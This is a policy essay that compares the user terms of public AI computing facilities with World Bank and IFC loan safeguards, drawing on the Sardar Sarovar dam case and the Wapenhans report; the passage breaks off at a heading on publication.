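# Safety conditions on public AI computing: what development-bank safeguards can teach

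## What public compute facilities and development banks do

A public compute facility is a computing centre for artificial intelligence that governments fund, wholly or partly, and that many outside users share. Researchers and companies apply for time on the machines to train and run AI models, and usually pay little or nothing. Development banks offer a precedent for governments that might ask for safety measures in return. These government-owned lenders finance roads, dams and schools, mostly in poorer countries. For decades they have attached safeguards to their loans, meaning requirements to prevent or repair harm to people or the environment.

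Computing power for AI is scarce, so its suppliers can set terms for it. This is usually called leverage, meaning that one side changes its behaviour because it needs what the other supplies. More than 300 research projects had already queued for New York's newest state-funded machine when it came fully online in August 2026, according to UBNow's *Empire AI Beta, housed at UB, now fully online* (2026). Britain's research funding agency, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), allocates time partly by lottery when it has too few hours for all applicants, according to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*. But a queue for free computing time shows only that people want it at no charge, and some of them could perhaps buy it elsewhere.

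### Compute and how facilities ration it

"Compute" is the industry term for computing power. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, uses it in its briefing *Mapping global approaches to public compute* (2024) to cover hardware, software and supporting equipment such as cabling and cooling. The most important part for AI is the graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip first built to draw the pictures in video games. GPUs do many simple calculations at once, and training an AI model consists largely of such calculations, which repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers to fit a large body of data.

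Facilities measure computing time in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour, so ten GPUs running for five hours use fifty GPU-hours. Each accepted project receives an allocation, a fixed amount of computing time to use within a set period.

Under the British entry-level scheme, UKRI awards each successful project up to 10,000 GPU-hours to use within three months, enough to keep four or five GPUs running continuously. The largest British machine, Isambard-AI, has 5,448 GPUs and could provide the whole allocation in under two hours. Users who have used more than 90% of their award can ask once for an extra 50% of the original amount. The allocation is suited to testing an idea or adapting an existing model, but the biggest models need far more. Meta used about 31 million GPU-hours to train the largest version of its Llama 3.1 model in 2024.

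Larger allocations take longer to get. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU) buys and shares supercomputers. Slides from EuroHPC JU (2026) list twelve-month allocations for scientific AI projects after about one month of expert review, and twelve-month "extreme scale" allocations after about six months.

### The main facilities

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is mainly a clearing house for computing resources that other organisations supply. The National Science Foundation (NSF) started it as a pilot in January 2024 and says it has since supported over 800 research projects, with help from more than 25 private partners. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) puts the total at about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states. GovExec (2026) reported that the pilot was going to expire in January 2026, but the NSF is now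 making it permanent. In September 2026 the agency announced an operations centre under the San Diego Supercomputer Center, with $35 million in funding over five years. The centre will run a common portal, train users and coordinate the suppliers, which include federal agencies, universities and companies such as NVIDIA and Microsoft. No organisation in this arrangement has quite the same role as a development bank, because the office that users deal with does not own most of the resources they use.

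Europe has the largest shared network. EuroHPC JU has deployed 12 supercomputers and is setting up 19 "AI Factories", centres that combine an AI supercomputer with data, training and advice, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). Thirteen "Antennas" give countries without such a centre remote access to one. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Update* counted 30,324 GPUs in the working systems early in 2026, with about 27,000 more on the way, and 2,334 projects since the first machines opened to users in late 2021. Researchers, public bodies and companies can apply, and access through the joint calls is free, according to EuroHPC JU's *FAQs*. Eligible countries include several outside the EU, such as Tunisia, Israel and Georgia.

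The UK's AI Research Resource consists of two machines, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Zenith in Cambridge. Zenith replaced an older computer, Dawn, in October 2026. The government has promised to expand the resource twentyfold by 2030. UKRI accepts applicants from universities, industry and other organisations in the UK. Businesses must pay part of their project's costs. Free compute can make up at most 70% of the eligible costs for a small firm doing a feasibility study, and at most 25% for a large firm developing a product.

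Empire AI serves only New York State. Its *Who We Are* page lists ten member institutions, including Columbia, Cornell and the state and city university systems. The first machine, Alpha, supported more than 130 projects. According to Empire AI, the second, Beta, cost $40 million and has 288 recent NVIDIA GPUs. A much bigger permanent centre should follow by the end of 2027. Empire AI is for academic research, so companies are not among its users.

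CalCompute, in California, is still a plan. A 2025 state law provides for a 14-member consortium to design a public computing cluster that advances "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable" AI, and to recommend how to choose users and projects. The consortium's report is due on January 1, 2027. But the section creating CalCompute takes effect only once the legislature sets money aside for it, according to the text on the legal site Counsel Stack. An undated page by California Compute, a site that follows the project, lists no such appropriation. The State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, an official register entry, lists the deadline and no filed report. If the legislature funds the cluster, California will write the rules for users before anyone uses it, which is unusual.

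### Which facilities states share

Of these five, only the European network, EuroHPC, pools machines between countries. Its governing board consists of the European Commission, 38 participating states and three private members. The EU and the states split the cost of the machines. EuroHPC reserves half of the computing time for researchers across the EU, and the member states decide who gets the rest, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute. A safety condition on one half of a machine's time would therefore not automatically bind users of the other half.

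The next European facilities will have different owners. In July 2026 EuroHPC JU invited bids for up to seven "AI Gigafactories", each with more than 100,000 processors, according to EuroHPC JU slides. Industry-led consortia will build and run them, and public funders will jointly buy computing time. An earlier question-and-answer note from EuroHPC JU describes public payments tied to construction milestones, much as a development bank pays out a loan. Those payments go to the builder, though, not to the people who will train models there. Governments could set safety terms for these users in the contract for the hours they buy, but terms for the hours that the owner sells privately would be harder to get.

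Several people proposed wider international pools in 2026. None of the proposals has yet produced a working facility on the European pattern.

Nigeria made the most concrete proposal in October, at a conference in Abuja on shared African compute that the Build Conference's *Building Africa’s Shared Compute and AI Infrastructure* (2026) announced. Camara's *Infrastructures IA* reported that Nigerian officials want to link their country's GPUs with those of Rwanda, Senegal and Kenya so that the four countries could develop language models that none of them could run alone.

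In February, at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, India had floated a looser scheme called MAITRI to help countries share compute, data and models. India has compute of its own to share, with over 38,000 GPUs in a subsidised national facility, according to the government's Press Information Bureau. In a session recorded in Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* (2026), the Indian official Saurabh Garg described MAITRI as voluntary and non-binding. Countries would adopt and adapt it as they chose, which leaves little room for an intermediary to set terms.

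At the same session Shaun Seow, who heads an Asian philanthropic alliance, objected that distance is an obstacle. Signals between India and Indonesia take 50 to 100 milliseconds, and many countries require companies to process data at home. The delay would hamper a training run spread over four countries, but it matters much less when a researcher in Dakar sends a job to a machine in Abuja and waits for the result. Africa also needs less computing than the talk of continental pools suggests. The technologist Shikoh Gitau told the session that the continent needs 2.5 million GPU-hours a year and has access to about 5% of that. New York's 288-GPU Beta, running continuously, would supply the full amount.

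Two other proposals look more like a development bank. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a $3 billion global fund to help developing countries with skills, data and affordable computing power (UN News, 2026). The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) outlines a framework of regional hubs and shared compute, with a voluntary trust fund or credits to pay for access. Under either plan, money from many governments could go to poorer states, which would have to deal with whoever ran the fund.

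### How a development bank lends

A development bank finances projects meant to reduce poverty or build infrastructure. The best known is the World Bank, which dates from 1944 and has 189 member countries. Asia, Africa and Latin America also have regional development banks. Member governments hold shares, and their votes depend mostly on how many they hold, so the United States, as the largest shareholder, has the most votes at the World Bank. Borrowing governments are members too, so they have a vote, though often a small one, on the rules they borrow under.

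The World Bank raises much of its money by selling bonds. Investors accept low interest because so many governments back the bank, which then lends the money to middle-income countries at a slightly higher rate than it pays. A separate fund, which donor governments refill every few years, gives the poorest countries grants or loans at little or no interest. Most borrowers are governments and public agencies. A sister organisation, the International Finance Corporation, lends to private companies.

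Suppose a government proposes a dam. Bank staff first judge whether the project fits the lending plan for that country. The government then prepares the project, which often takes a year or more. Engineers design the dam, economists estimate the returns, and other specialists find out who lives in the valley it will flood. Bank staff then appraise the project by checking this work and settling which safeguards the loan will carry. The two sides negotiate an agreement, and the bank's board, which represents the member governments, votes on it.

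The bank pays out the loan in instalments, commonly over five years or longer, as the borrower presents bills or reaches agreed results. Bank staff visit the site during this time, and the bank can suspend payments if the borrower breaks the agreement. Payments end on the closing date, when the bank cancels any money the borrower has not drawn, and staff write a completion report. The borrower can take decades more to repay the loan.

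### Where the two match and where they differ

Most parts of a loan have a counterpart in a grant of computing time, some closer than others.

| Development lending | Public compute | How close the match is |
|---|---|---|
| Lender | Facility, with the agency that funds it | Close for EuroHPC; loose for NAIRR, where many suppliers own the machines |
| Borrower | User: a researcher or firm with an approved project | Borrowing states part-own the bank; most users own no part of the facility |
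| Appraisal | Review of the application | Often a year or more with preparation, against one to six months for the EuroHPC JU science allocations |
| Loan | Allocation | Both support a named project for a set period |
| Instalment | Staged release of GPU-hours | The one-off top-up from UKRI resembles a second instalment |
| Borrower's own contribution | A firm's own share of project costs | Close in the UK |
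| Completion report | Final report by the user | EuroHPC JU asks for one |
| Affected community | People harmed by an AI system | Weak, since nobody may know in advance who they are |

The plainest difference is who receives the resource. Borrowers are mostly states, while the Ada Lovelace Institute found that academic researchers remain the main users of many public compute facilities, and the European programme also courts small firms and start-ups. A ministry that borrows for a dam can hire staff to manage the safeguards, but a doctoral student with 10,000 GPU-hours cannot. At, say, $3 per hour, that allocation is worth $30,000, while a development loan often runs to tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Paperwork that costs little relative to the loan could therefore cost more than the allocation is worth. However, a student cannot put diplomatic pressure on a facility's owners as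 a borrowing state can on a bank's.

Development-bank borrowers also have to repay their loans, while users of a public compute facility use up their allocated hours, keep the trained model and owe no money. This leaves the facility with less leverage once the hours are gone, because it has no debt to call in. But the allocation is a gift, and it seems fair to ask more of someone who receives a gift than of someone who will repay with interest. Development banks also make grants, so the contrast is not absolute.

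Harm from a trained model is harder to locate in advance than harm from a dam. A dam floods a particular valley, and officials can count the households there before construction starts. A trained model is a file that its maker can copy or publish and strangers can alter. The person it eventually harms may live on another continent and never learn which model was involved or which public machine trained it. The data centre is an exception, because it draws power and water in one place. The Ada Lovelace Institute cites a projection that data centres could take 28% of Ireland's electricity by 2031. Ordinary loan safeguards would suit this harm quite well, but the duty would fall on whoever builds and runs the facility, not on its users.

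## How development banks came to attach safeguards to loans

The World Bank had been lending for more than thirty years before it set out, in February 1980, what borrowers owed to people displaced by their projects. The policy covered involuntary resettlement, the forced removal of people to make way for a project. Borrowers had to plan where those people would go and how they would regain at least their old standard of living. In *A Historic Landmark in Development*, the sociologist Michael Cernea (2011) looked back on his part in creating the policy, which his editors called the first of its kind in the world.

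Brookings' *Is the World Bank Retreating from Protecting People Displaced by its Policies?* (2014) traces the Bank's later policies on the environment and indigenous peoples back to this one. The Bank adopted a rule on tribal people in 1982 and one on the environment in May 1984. The environmental rule required staff to have impact studies when they appraised a project and to judge how the borrower would prevent serious damage. The Bank had written its main safeguards by March 1985, when its board approved a huge dam in India without following any of them.

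### The Sardar Sarovar dam

The Sardar Sarovar dam is on the Narmada river in Gujarat, in western India. India wanted it to provide electricity, irrigation and drinking water for about 30 million people in a drought-prone region. The reservoir would flood land in 245 villages. Most of the affected families lived upstream in the state of Madhya Pradesh, while most of the irrigated fields would be in Gujarat.

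The Bank approved $450 million, with $300 million for the dam and power plant and the rest for canals. According to the World Bank's *Project Completion Report* (1995), the $300 million consisted of a $100 million credit from the Bank's fund for poor countries and a $200 million loan on ordinary terms. The agreements contained 22 covenants, or binding promises, on health, resettlement and the environment, 16 of them on resettlement. But the Bank lent nothing for resettlement or environmental work, so India had to find that money itself.

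The covenants were based on very little preparation. The World Bank's *Memorandum to Executive Directors on the Sardar Sarovar Dam and Power Project* (1995) includes a list of the lapses by the Bank's own evaluators. The rules required environmental studies before approval, but the Bank instead accepted a promise of a work plan by December 1985. India delivered the plan in August 1993. Its environment ministry had not cleared the project when the Bank's board voted, and gave only conditional clearance two years later.

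Nobody had properly counted the people in the valley either. The Bank estimated in its appraisal that there were about 10,700 families, but later surveys found about 41,000 families, or 131,000 people. Population growth explains some of the difference. The first count also left out adult sons, landless families and people who farmed government land without title, and many of the valley's tribal people were in that last group.

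Indian and foreign campaign groups took up the case in 1989, and many villagers vowed to drown in their homes rather than leave. Japan, which had planned to finance the turbines, withdrew in 1991 because of the poor resettlement work. That year the Bank's president, Barber Conable, commissioned the first independent review of any Bank project. It became known as the Morse Commission after its chairman, Bradford Morse, a former US congressman who had run the UN Development Programme. Thomas Berger, a Canadian authority on human rights, was his deputy.

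The commission worked for about ten months and held meetings in dozens of villages. It presented its findings on June 18, 1992, and the World Bank's internal memo *Morse Commission and Environmental Defense Fund Press Conferences* (1992) records what Morse and Berger told reporters. They said that neither the Bank nor India had adequately assessed the effects on people, so neither could judge whether the protective measures were sufficient. The canals would affect another 140,000 people, but the project had made no provision for resettling them when the Bank approved it. Environmental studies were being done during construction instead of before it. The commission thought the Bank had made things worse by pressing the Indian states for years to make gradual improvements. Morse considered the Bank's guidelines the most advanced of any international lender and blamed "the failure to observe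 them."

The commission recommended that the Bank "step back" and that construction stop until the studies were complete. Morse told reporters that he was not asking the Bank to stop its payments, but he thought nobody could make an informed decision while building went on. One reporter asked why 100,000 people should matter so much when 40 million might benefit. Berger replied that under international standards, which India and the Bank had helped to develop, displaced people are entitled to regain their previous living standard. On this view, a safeguard is a minimum that every project has to meet, even if the project would greatly benefit other people.

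The Bank's managers accepted most of the findings but rejected the remedy. They wanted to keep lending and to set India measurable targets, or benchmarks. The Government of Gujarat attacked the commission's work in *No Cancelling Tomorrow* (1992). In October Morse and Berger, writing as the Independent Review (1992), complained to the Bank's new president, Lewis Preston, that a management paper for the board misrepresented their findings and even used their report to support the gradual approach they had condemned.

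The board split when it met on October 23, 1992, according to Down To Earth's *International opinion divided on funding* (1993). Germany, Canada, Japan, Norway and Australia favoured suspending payments for construction. China, Libya and Kuwait wanted to reject the Morse report and carry on. The board decided to continue, provided that India met the benchmarks by March 31, 1993. Britain's government told parliament that payments would have to stop then if India had made no real progress (Hansard, 1992).

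By then the Bank had lost much of its leverage. India had drawn all the cheap credit for the dam by September, a month before the vote, so the threat applied mainly to the costlier loan. The Bank also kept paying out money during the six months of probation. It had paid out $230 million of the $450 million by October and expected to pay another $40 million by March, according to a second answer in Hansard (1992).

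The benchmarks required India to count the affected people, write a full resettlement plan for each state, strengthen the offices in charge and find land. Finding land was among the hardest of these tasks. Madhya Pradesh still had to acquire 2,000 hectares when the deadline came. Maharashtra, the third state involved, wanted to settle tribal families on 1,500 hectares of forest, but India's environment ministry, applying the country's forest conservation law, refused to release it.

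On March 29, 1993, two days before the deadline, India asked the Bank to cancel the remaining $181.5 million. Ministers told parliament that India had substantially met the benchmarks and was leaving because opponents had politicised the project. Nitish Kumar, an opposition member, called this a face-saving device (Lok Sabha, *Sardar Sarovar Project*, 1993). Foreign campaigners suspected that the Bank, to save its own reputation, had pushed India into refusing the money (Probe International, *Was India forced to reject World Bank aid?*, 1993). Some later writers, including the political economist Robert Wade (*Muddy waters*, 2011), say the Bank cancelled the loan. The Bank's records show that India made the formal request, but not how much pressure came first.

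The next day, the Bank's top lawyer, Ibrahim Shihata, reminded colleagues that India still had to keep its promises. His *Office Memorandum from Ibrahim Shihata* (1993) cited a clause in the Bank's standard terms under which all obligations survive a cancellation. He may have been right about the law, but the Bank had no more dam payments to withhold on this project. The cancelled money was about 3% of the estimated $5.6 billion cost of the whole scheme, and the Indian states agreed to replace it. India's prime minister formally opened the dam in 2017 with resettlement still incomplete, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *Controversial Sardar Sarovar Project dam set to displace thousands* (2017).

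Still, the safeguards achieved something. Gujarat set up committees to buy farmland for displaced families at market prices, and the states began to treat adult sons as separate families with their own claims. The evidence comes from the Bank, which had an interest in finding successes, but in the same documents its evaluators rated its appraisal and supervision unsatisfactory. They reported that resettlement sped up after the Bank gave it more attention in 1989, and again after the Morse report. The rules had been in force since 1980, so scrutiny seems to explain much of the improvement.

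### The Wapenhans report and the approval culture

A second inquiry in 1992 helps to explain why Bank staff would let such a project through. In February Preston had asked one of his vice-presidents, Willi Wapenhans, to examine the Bank's entire project portfolio. Wapenhans and his task force used the Bank's existing project ratings and consulted staff and borrowers at length. They covered about 1,800 current projects in 113 countries, according to Global Policy Forum.

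According to the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *How the Wapenhans report came to change the World Bank 30 years ago*, the share of running projects with major problems rose from 11% in 1981 to 20% in 1991. Among projects in their fourth or fifth year, it was about 30%. Global Policy Forum reported that 37.5% of projects completed in 1991 counted as failures, up from 15% in 1981. The two series measure different things, and the staff who rated running projects were often responsible for them, so the 20% figure is probably too low. Neither series measures breaches of safeguards. A project could fail because it was too complicated or because the borrower bought the wrong equipment.

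Wapenhans put much of the blame on what became known as an approval culture, the habit of rewarding staff more for getting projects approved than for how the projects turned out. He told Preston in a cover note that the Bank's record was "presently measured in commitments and not in developmental achievements". The note is in a World Bank archive folder, *Portfolio Management Task Force* (1992), with memos on how staff spent their time. On average the Bank spent 12 staff weeks a year supervising a project, only four of them in the field. Gautam Kaji, the vice-president for East Asia, recalled that two-thirds of staff time on a project had once come after appraisal. By 1992 the share was less than half.

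Preston wrote that the board's directors and the borrowers emphasized new lending as strongly as staff did. Peter Richardson, a member of the task force, suggested adding a line about the board's priorities so that sympathetic directors could use it to lecture their colleagues.

The review also gave reasons for caution about adding safeguards. Wapenhans wanted stricter enforcement of contracts, but Kaji reported that borrowers and project managers felt overwhelmed by the Bank's requirements, and Preston concluded that the Bank applied its priorities too routinely, with too little regard for what each country could carry out. If Kaji and Preston were right, adding requirements without adding supervision would have made the problem worse.

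### From the two reports to the Inspection Panel

Preston set up the Wapenhans task force four months before Morse reported, so the Wapenhans review could not have been a response to the Morse report, although the World Bank Inspection Panel's official history presents it as one. The two inquiries began separately and reinforced each other. Morse had found staff ignoring the rules on one dam, which the Bank could have called an exception. This was much harder to argue after Wapenhans, because the incentives he described applied to every project.

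On the day Morse reported, the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, had asked for a permanent appeals body, which it estimated would cost about $5 million a year. The decisive push came from the US Congress, which had to approve the American contribution to the Bank's fund for the poorest countries. A subcommittee under Representative Barney Frank heard testimony from people whom Bank projects had harmed, and threatened to block the money unless the Bank reformed. The Bank now faced a funder's conditions and an approaching deadline, as India had when the Bank was the funder.

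In September 1993 the World Bank's board created the Inspection Panel, which investigates complaints that the Bank has broken its own rules. The wording of those rules then mattered more, because people outside the Bank could hold staff to it.

The World Bank issued a fuller resettlement policy in 1990 and revised it in 2001. Brookings counts the 2001 version among the revisions that strengthened the policy, but critics cited in Forced Migration Review's *Creating poverty* objected that it weakened the policy. The Bank eventually had ten safeguard policies, six environmental, two social and two legal. In *The World Bank and Human Rights*, the lawyer Dana Clark wrote that they were among the most comprehensive in the world on paper, but that the Bank often violated them.

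The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Safeguards and Sustainability Policies in a Changing World* (2010) rated 85% of the preparation and appraisal work satisfactory for projects that the Bank approved between 1999 and 2008. But it found inadequate environmental and social supervision in more than a third of projects. Preparation had improved a great deal since the mid-1990s. Supervision after approval was still the weak point, as one would expect in an institution with an approval culture.

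### How loan safeguards work now

In August 2016 the Bank's board approved the Environmental and Social Framework to replace most of the old policies. It has applied to new investment projects since October 2018. The framework contains ten standards for borrowers, on subjects such as labour and biodiversity, and a policy on the Bank's own duties.

Bank staff first give a dam project a risk class of high, substantial, moderate or low. They base the class on the project's type, size and location, and on the borrower's ability and willingness to manage the risks, so the same dam could get a higher class in one country than in another. The class determines how closely the Bank will check the later steps, and staff can change it if conditions change. The old system had three main classes, A, B and C. Class B, for substantial risks, grew from 37% to 51% of projects over the period the World Bank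 Independent Evaluation Group studied, and the evaluators complained that it mixed serious risks with modest ones. The new system splits class B.

The borrower, not the Bank, then assesses the likely harm, and must hire independent specialists if the project is high-risk. The planners must first try to avoid each harm, then to reduce it, and only then to repair or compensate for what remains. For the dam, that means asking whether a lower wall would flood fewer homes before working out what to pay the people who lose theirs.

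The Bank then publishes the draft assessments for high-risk and substantial-risk projects before it completes its appraisal. The borrower has to consult the people affected, in a language and form they can understand, and set up a way for them to raise grievances. Consultation continues for the life of the project because some effects appear only once work starts.

The Bank and the borrower then write a commitment plan, which sets out what the borrower will do and by when. The plan is part of the loan agreement, so breaking it is a breach of contract. A plan for the dam might name the date by which the ministry must hire a resettlement specialist, the surveys it must finish and the reports it owes the Bank. The two sides can amend the plan if something unexpected happens.

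The borrower must meet some of these duties before the Bank releases money. The agreement may say that the loan does not take effect until the borrower has set up a resettlement office, or that the Bank will not pay for one part of the dam until a particular plan is ready. Other duties must be met before the work itself can go ahead. In general, a borrower must pay compensation before it takes people's land, and must not start an activity that could do serious damage until the measures to control that damage are in place.

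The older policies required most assessments and plans before approval. The framework lets the borrower finish some of them later, by dates set in the commitment plan. This is sensible when nobody yet knows which villages a road will cross, but it allows a little of what Morse objected to on the Narmada project, where studies were done during construction. The protection now depends on someone noticing that a plan is late and refusing to let construction start.

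Once the Bank starts paying out the loan, the borrower monitors the project and reports to the Bank regularly, and it must tell the Bank promptly about serious accidents. Bank staff check the reports, and on riskier projects they may bring in outside monitors. If the borrower has not carried out the whole plan by the time the loan closes, the Bank can keep monitoring.

When a borrower breaks the agreement, staff usually start by negotiating a remedy with a deadline. The Bank can also suspend payments for all or part of the project. After thirty days of suspension, it can cancel the money it has not yet paid out, and in some cases it can demand early repayment of the money it has. These measures work best early on, while the Bank still holds most of the loan.

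The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group estimated that safeguards under the old policies cost borrowers the equivalent of about 5% of the Bank's financing, or 3% of a project's total cost.

### The standards for private companies

The International Finance Corporation (IFC), which lends to companies, used much the same safeguards until 2006, when it replaced them with eight performance standards. The old policies prescribed procedures, such as producing a particular plan before approval. The performance standards describe results that the company has to achieve, and the IFC expects it to run a management system for achieving them. If the company falls short, the IFC has remedies under the contract.

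The IFC's standards covered working conditions and the safety of nearby communities. The Bank's own policies mostly left these out until the 2018 framework moved closer to the IFC's approach. The IFC's standards also spread to other lenders through the Equator Principles, a voluntary code for project lending that follows them. By October 2009, 67 financial institutions had adopted the code.

| | World Bank policies before 2018 | World Bank framework since 2018 | IFC performance standards |
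|---|---|---|---|
| Who borrows | Mostly governments | Mostly governments | Private companies |
| Main risk classes | A, B, C | High, substantial, moderate, low | A, B, C |
| Labour and community safety | Little coverage | Covered | Covered |
| When plans are due | Mostly before approval | Some before approval, others by dates in the commitment plan | Before investment, with dated steps to close any gaps |
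| Routine monitoring | Bank staff check that the borrower follows its plan | Borrower reports and Bank staff check | Company reports each year and IFC staff check |

The IFC's approach gives companies more reason to treat the rules as their own, and the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group found that companies had become more accepting of them. The evaluators were concerned about how much the approach relied on companies' own reports, which outsiders often could not see or verify. More than a quarter of IFC projects had inadequate supervision, and the new standards had not significantly changed this.

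The IFC last revised its standards in 2012. It was still reviewing them in October 2026, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Fragile Remedy, Tempered Hope* (2026). One issue is what the standards cover. The IFC had invested in six Cambodian microfinance lenders, and some of their customers reported losing land as they struggled to repay. IFC managers argued that the standards covered what customers did with their loans, while other principles covered how the lenders collected repayments. The IFC's complaints body disagreed, but in June 2026 the board found no breach. A public compute facility would face a similar argument if its conditions did not specify whether they cover only training a model or also its later use.

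### Safeguards and policy conditions

Safeguards are easy to confuse with the policy conditions that made development banks notorious in the 1980s. The World Bank began making structural adjustment loans in 1980, the same year it adopted its first resettlement rule. These loans gave governments money for their general budgets in return for reforms such as cutting subsidies, opening trade or selling state companies. The Bank now calls this development policy lending and pays once the government has carried out the agreed reforms.

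A safeguard applies only to the project the bank finances, so a government that accepts resettlement rules for one dam may treat people differently at a dam it pays for itself. A policy condition, by contrast, aims to change how the government runs the country. A loan can have one without the other. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group left policy loans out of its evaluation because they carry different environmental and social requirements.

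Policy conditions raise a stronger objection about sovereignty than safeguards do. At a press conference right after Morse's, the Indian activist Smithu Kothari called adjustment loans part of an "economic warfare" against the Third World, because they changed countries' priorities. Kothari also wanted the Bank to be much stricter about protecting people from its dams. These positions are consistent, because a lender limits its own conduct when it refuses to pay for harm, but makes choices that normally belong to a country's voters when it demands a new trade policy.

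Most safety conditions on public compute would be safeguards rather than policy conditions. For example, a facility might grant GPU-hours for training a model and require the user to test that model for dangerous abilities before publishing it. That condition applies to one allocation and concerns harm from a model the public helped to make. A requirement that a company adopt safety rules for all its models, including those it trains on its own machines, would be closer to a policy condition. So would a rule that only countries with a particular AI law can join a shared pool. The IFC's standards fall in between, because a company's management system can affect more than the project the IFC finances.

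The narrower kind of condition is easier to justify but also to get around, because a company could follow every rule on the public machine and train its riskiest model elsewhere.

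## The conditions public compute facilities set today

Public compute facilities set many conditions, but most protect the machine, the funder or national security. The user terms of Isambard-AI, Empire AI, the American ACCESS programme and Finland's LUMI supercomputer do not require safety work on a model, such as assessing what harm it could do or testing whether it could help someone make a weapon or has other dangerous capabilities. They also do not limit the release of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run a copy of the model.

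By clicking to accept the University of Bristol's *Access Terms* (undated), each Isambard-AI user signs a contract for their whole institution. The terms also bind users to five other policies, most of them rules for the national academic network. Harrison's *Terms and conditions of use of Empire AI resources* is shorter, with 14 points. ACCESS gives researchers time on NSF-funded computers at American universities, and users must accept its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) every year. EuroHPC JU sets the rules for applying to its machines, and the centre that hosts each machine adds its own rules. The terms for LUMI, one of the largest of these machines, are now at version 2.0 (LUMI, 2026).

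| | Isambard-AI | Empire AI | ACCESS | LUMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Undated | July 29, 2025 | December 9, 2025 | February 10, 2026 |
| Who may use it | Normally people on a UKRI grant | People at member institutions who are domiciled in the US | Members of an approved project | Public and private users with an approved project |
| Purpose | The project as described to the university; no commercial use | The approved project | Open research, education and training; no financial gain | The purpose granted, normally research and innovation |
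| Security | Export control, background checks, approved data locations | No remote access from listed countries | Export control; project leaders vet members | Export control and sanctions |
| Ethics | No illegal or "immoral" use | Home institution's standards | Code of conduct for dealing with users and staff | Good research practice |
| Reporting | Information on request | Short report one month after the end | None in the policy | Progress report on request |
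| Publication | Share useful results with the public | Credit Empire AI in papers | Research must be intended for publication | Publish results unless agreed otherwise |
| Penalties | Suspension, closure of accounts, legal action | Suspension or closure without notice | Loss of access | Suspension or closure without notice |
| Safety work on the model | None | None | None | None |

The Isambard-AI ban on commercial use is hard to reconcile with UKRI's offer of subsidised computing to firms developing products. Some European hosts place other limits on what their machines can be used for. For example, the *General Terms of Use* for HPC Vega, a EuroHPC machine in Slovenia, limit it to civil applications.

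EuroHPC JU (2024) went further in a call for AI projects, requiring applicants to commit not to use their results for military purposes. This is a useful precedent because it covers what people do with the results after their computing time has run out, as a rule against publishing a dangerous model would also have to do.

### Security and export control

The section of the Isambard-AI terms titled "Artificial Intelligence and National Security" is mostly about keeping technology and data out of the wrong hands, rather than about AI safety. Users take full responsibility for obeying British and American export controls and the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which lets the British government block sensitive takeovers. They must also follow the Trusted Research principles, official guidance on the risks of working with foreign partners. They vouch for the answers they gave in any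 background check, and they may exchange data only with places that the university or UKRI has approved.

One clause in this part does concern AI itself, requiring users to run it "in accordance with any governmental guidance, regulations and/or law". Government guidance is not normally binding, but this clause arguably makes it part of the contract. If so, the British government could introduce a safety test for Isambard-AI users just by publishing guidance that recommends one. But the clause is so broad that users might not know which guidance counts.

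LUMI has the most developed procedure for handling breaches. The main change in its 2026 terms was to spell out users' responsibility for obeying the law, including export restrictions and sanctions. Under an annex on export restrictions, users and the bodies that allocate computing time must report any illegal research (LUMI, 2026). If LUMI suspects that someone has broken export rules or sanctions, Finnish law requires it to tell the foreign ministry's export control unit.

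A safety condition could use a similar procedure. Users would report a dangerous result to the facility, which would pass it to a named government office. But export control rests on a law and an official list of restricted goods. A facility that wanted to require tests for dangerous capabilities would first have to decide which capabilities to test for and how much danger to accept.

### Ethics and the law on AI

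The University of Bristol's *Schedule 1* excerpts the terms of the university's government grant. One clause describes running AI supercomputers as an emerging area with ethical and legal challenges. It makes "the parties" jointly responsible for identifying ethical issues in "the Project" and bringing them to whatever body must approve the work. The work cannot begin until that body agrees.

The ethics clause in the Isambard-AI grant requires someone to look for ethical problems in operating the machine, but not in the models that users train on it. The parties to the grant are the university and its funder, not the users. The grant defines the project as buying the machine, running it and managing access to it, and expressly excludes users' research. The Access Terms forbid users to put the university in breach of its grant, but that does not extend the clause to their models.

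The same schedule lists AI safety research among the machine's purposes and names the government's AI safety institute, under its earlier name of Frontier Model Taskforce, among the intended users. Isambard-AI supports this safety research but does not ask its other users to take precautions.

The other facilities have even less on ethics. Empire AI leaves the subject to its member institutions. LUMI refers users to a European code on research integrity. ACCESS has a code of conduct for dealing with other users and staff. The only reference to AI in the ACCESS policy is a ban on uploading allocation proposals to unapproved generative AI tools.

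Users also have to obey the law. The Isambard-AI terms require them to comply with the EU's AI Act "where relevant", but the university disclaims any responsibility for making sure that they do. The Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them and reduce serious risks. A model normally falls into this group if training it took more than 10^25 calculations. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took about 3.8 × 10^25 calculations to train. At the same rate per GPU-hour, a user would need about 8 million GPU-hours to reach the threshold, or more than 800 of UKRI's entry-level allocations.

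The Act also exempts models made solely for scientific research, so it requires little or no safety testing from the typical academic user. This is reasonable for most projects, but total computing power is a crude measure of danger. A fairly small model trained on viral genomes might worry a biosecurity expert far more than a larger one trained on weather records.

The most specific rules on AI come from CSC, the Finnish company that hosts LUMI. It also runs Aitta, a service that lets researchers send questions or data to ready-made AI models. CSC's *Aitta Terms Of Use* (2026), in force since May 7, forbid practices that the AI Act bans, such as social scoring and predictive policing. They also forbid uses that the Act classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. The Act allows these uses if the provider meets strict requirements, so CSC's terms are stricter than the law here.

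Aitta shows that the operator of a public machine can write rules about AI that go beyond its legal duties. But these rules cover the use of models that CSC supplies. A researcher who trains a new model on LUMI without using Aitta accepts only the general LUMI terms.

### Publication

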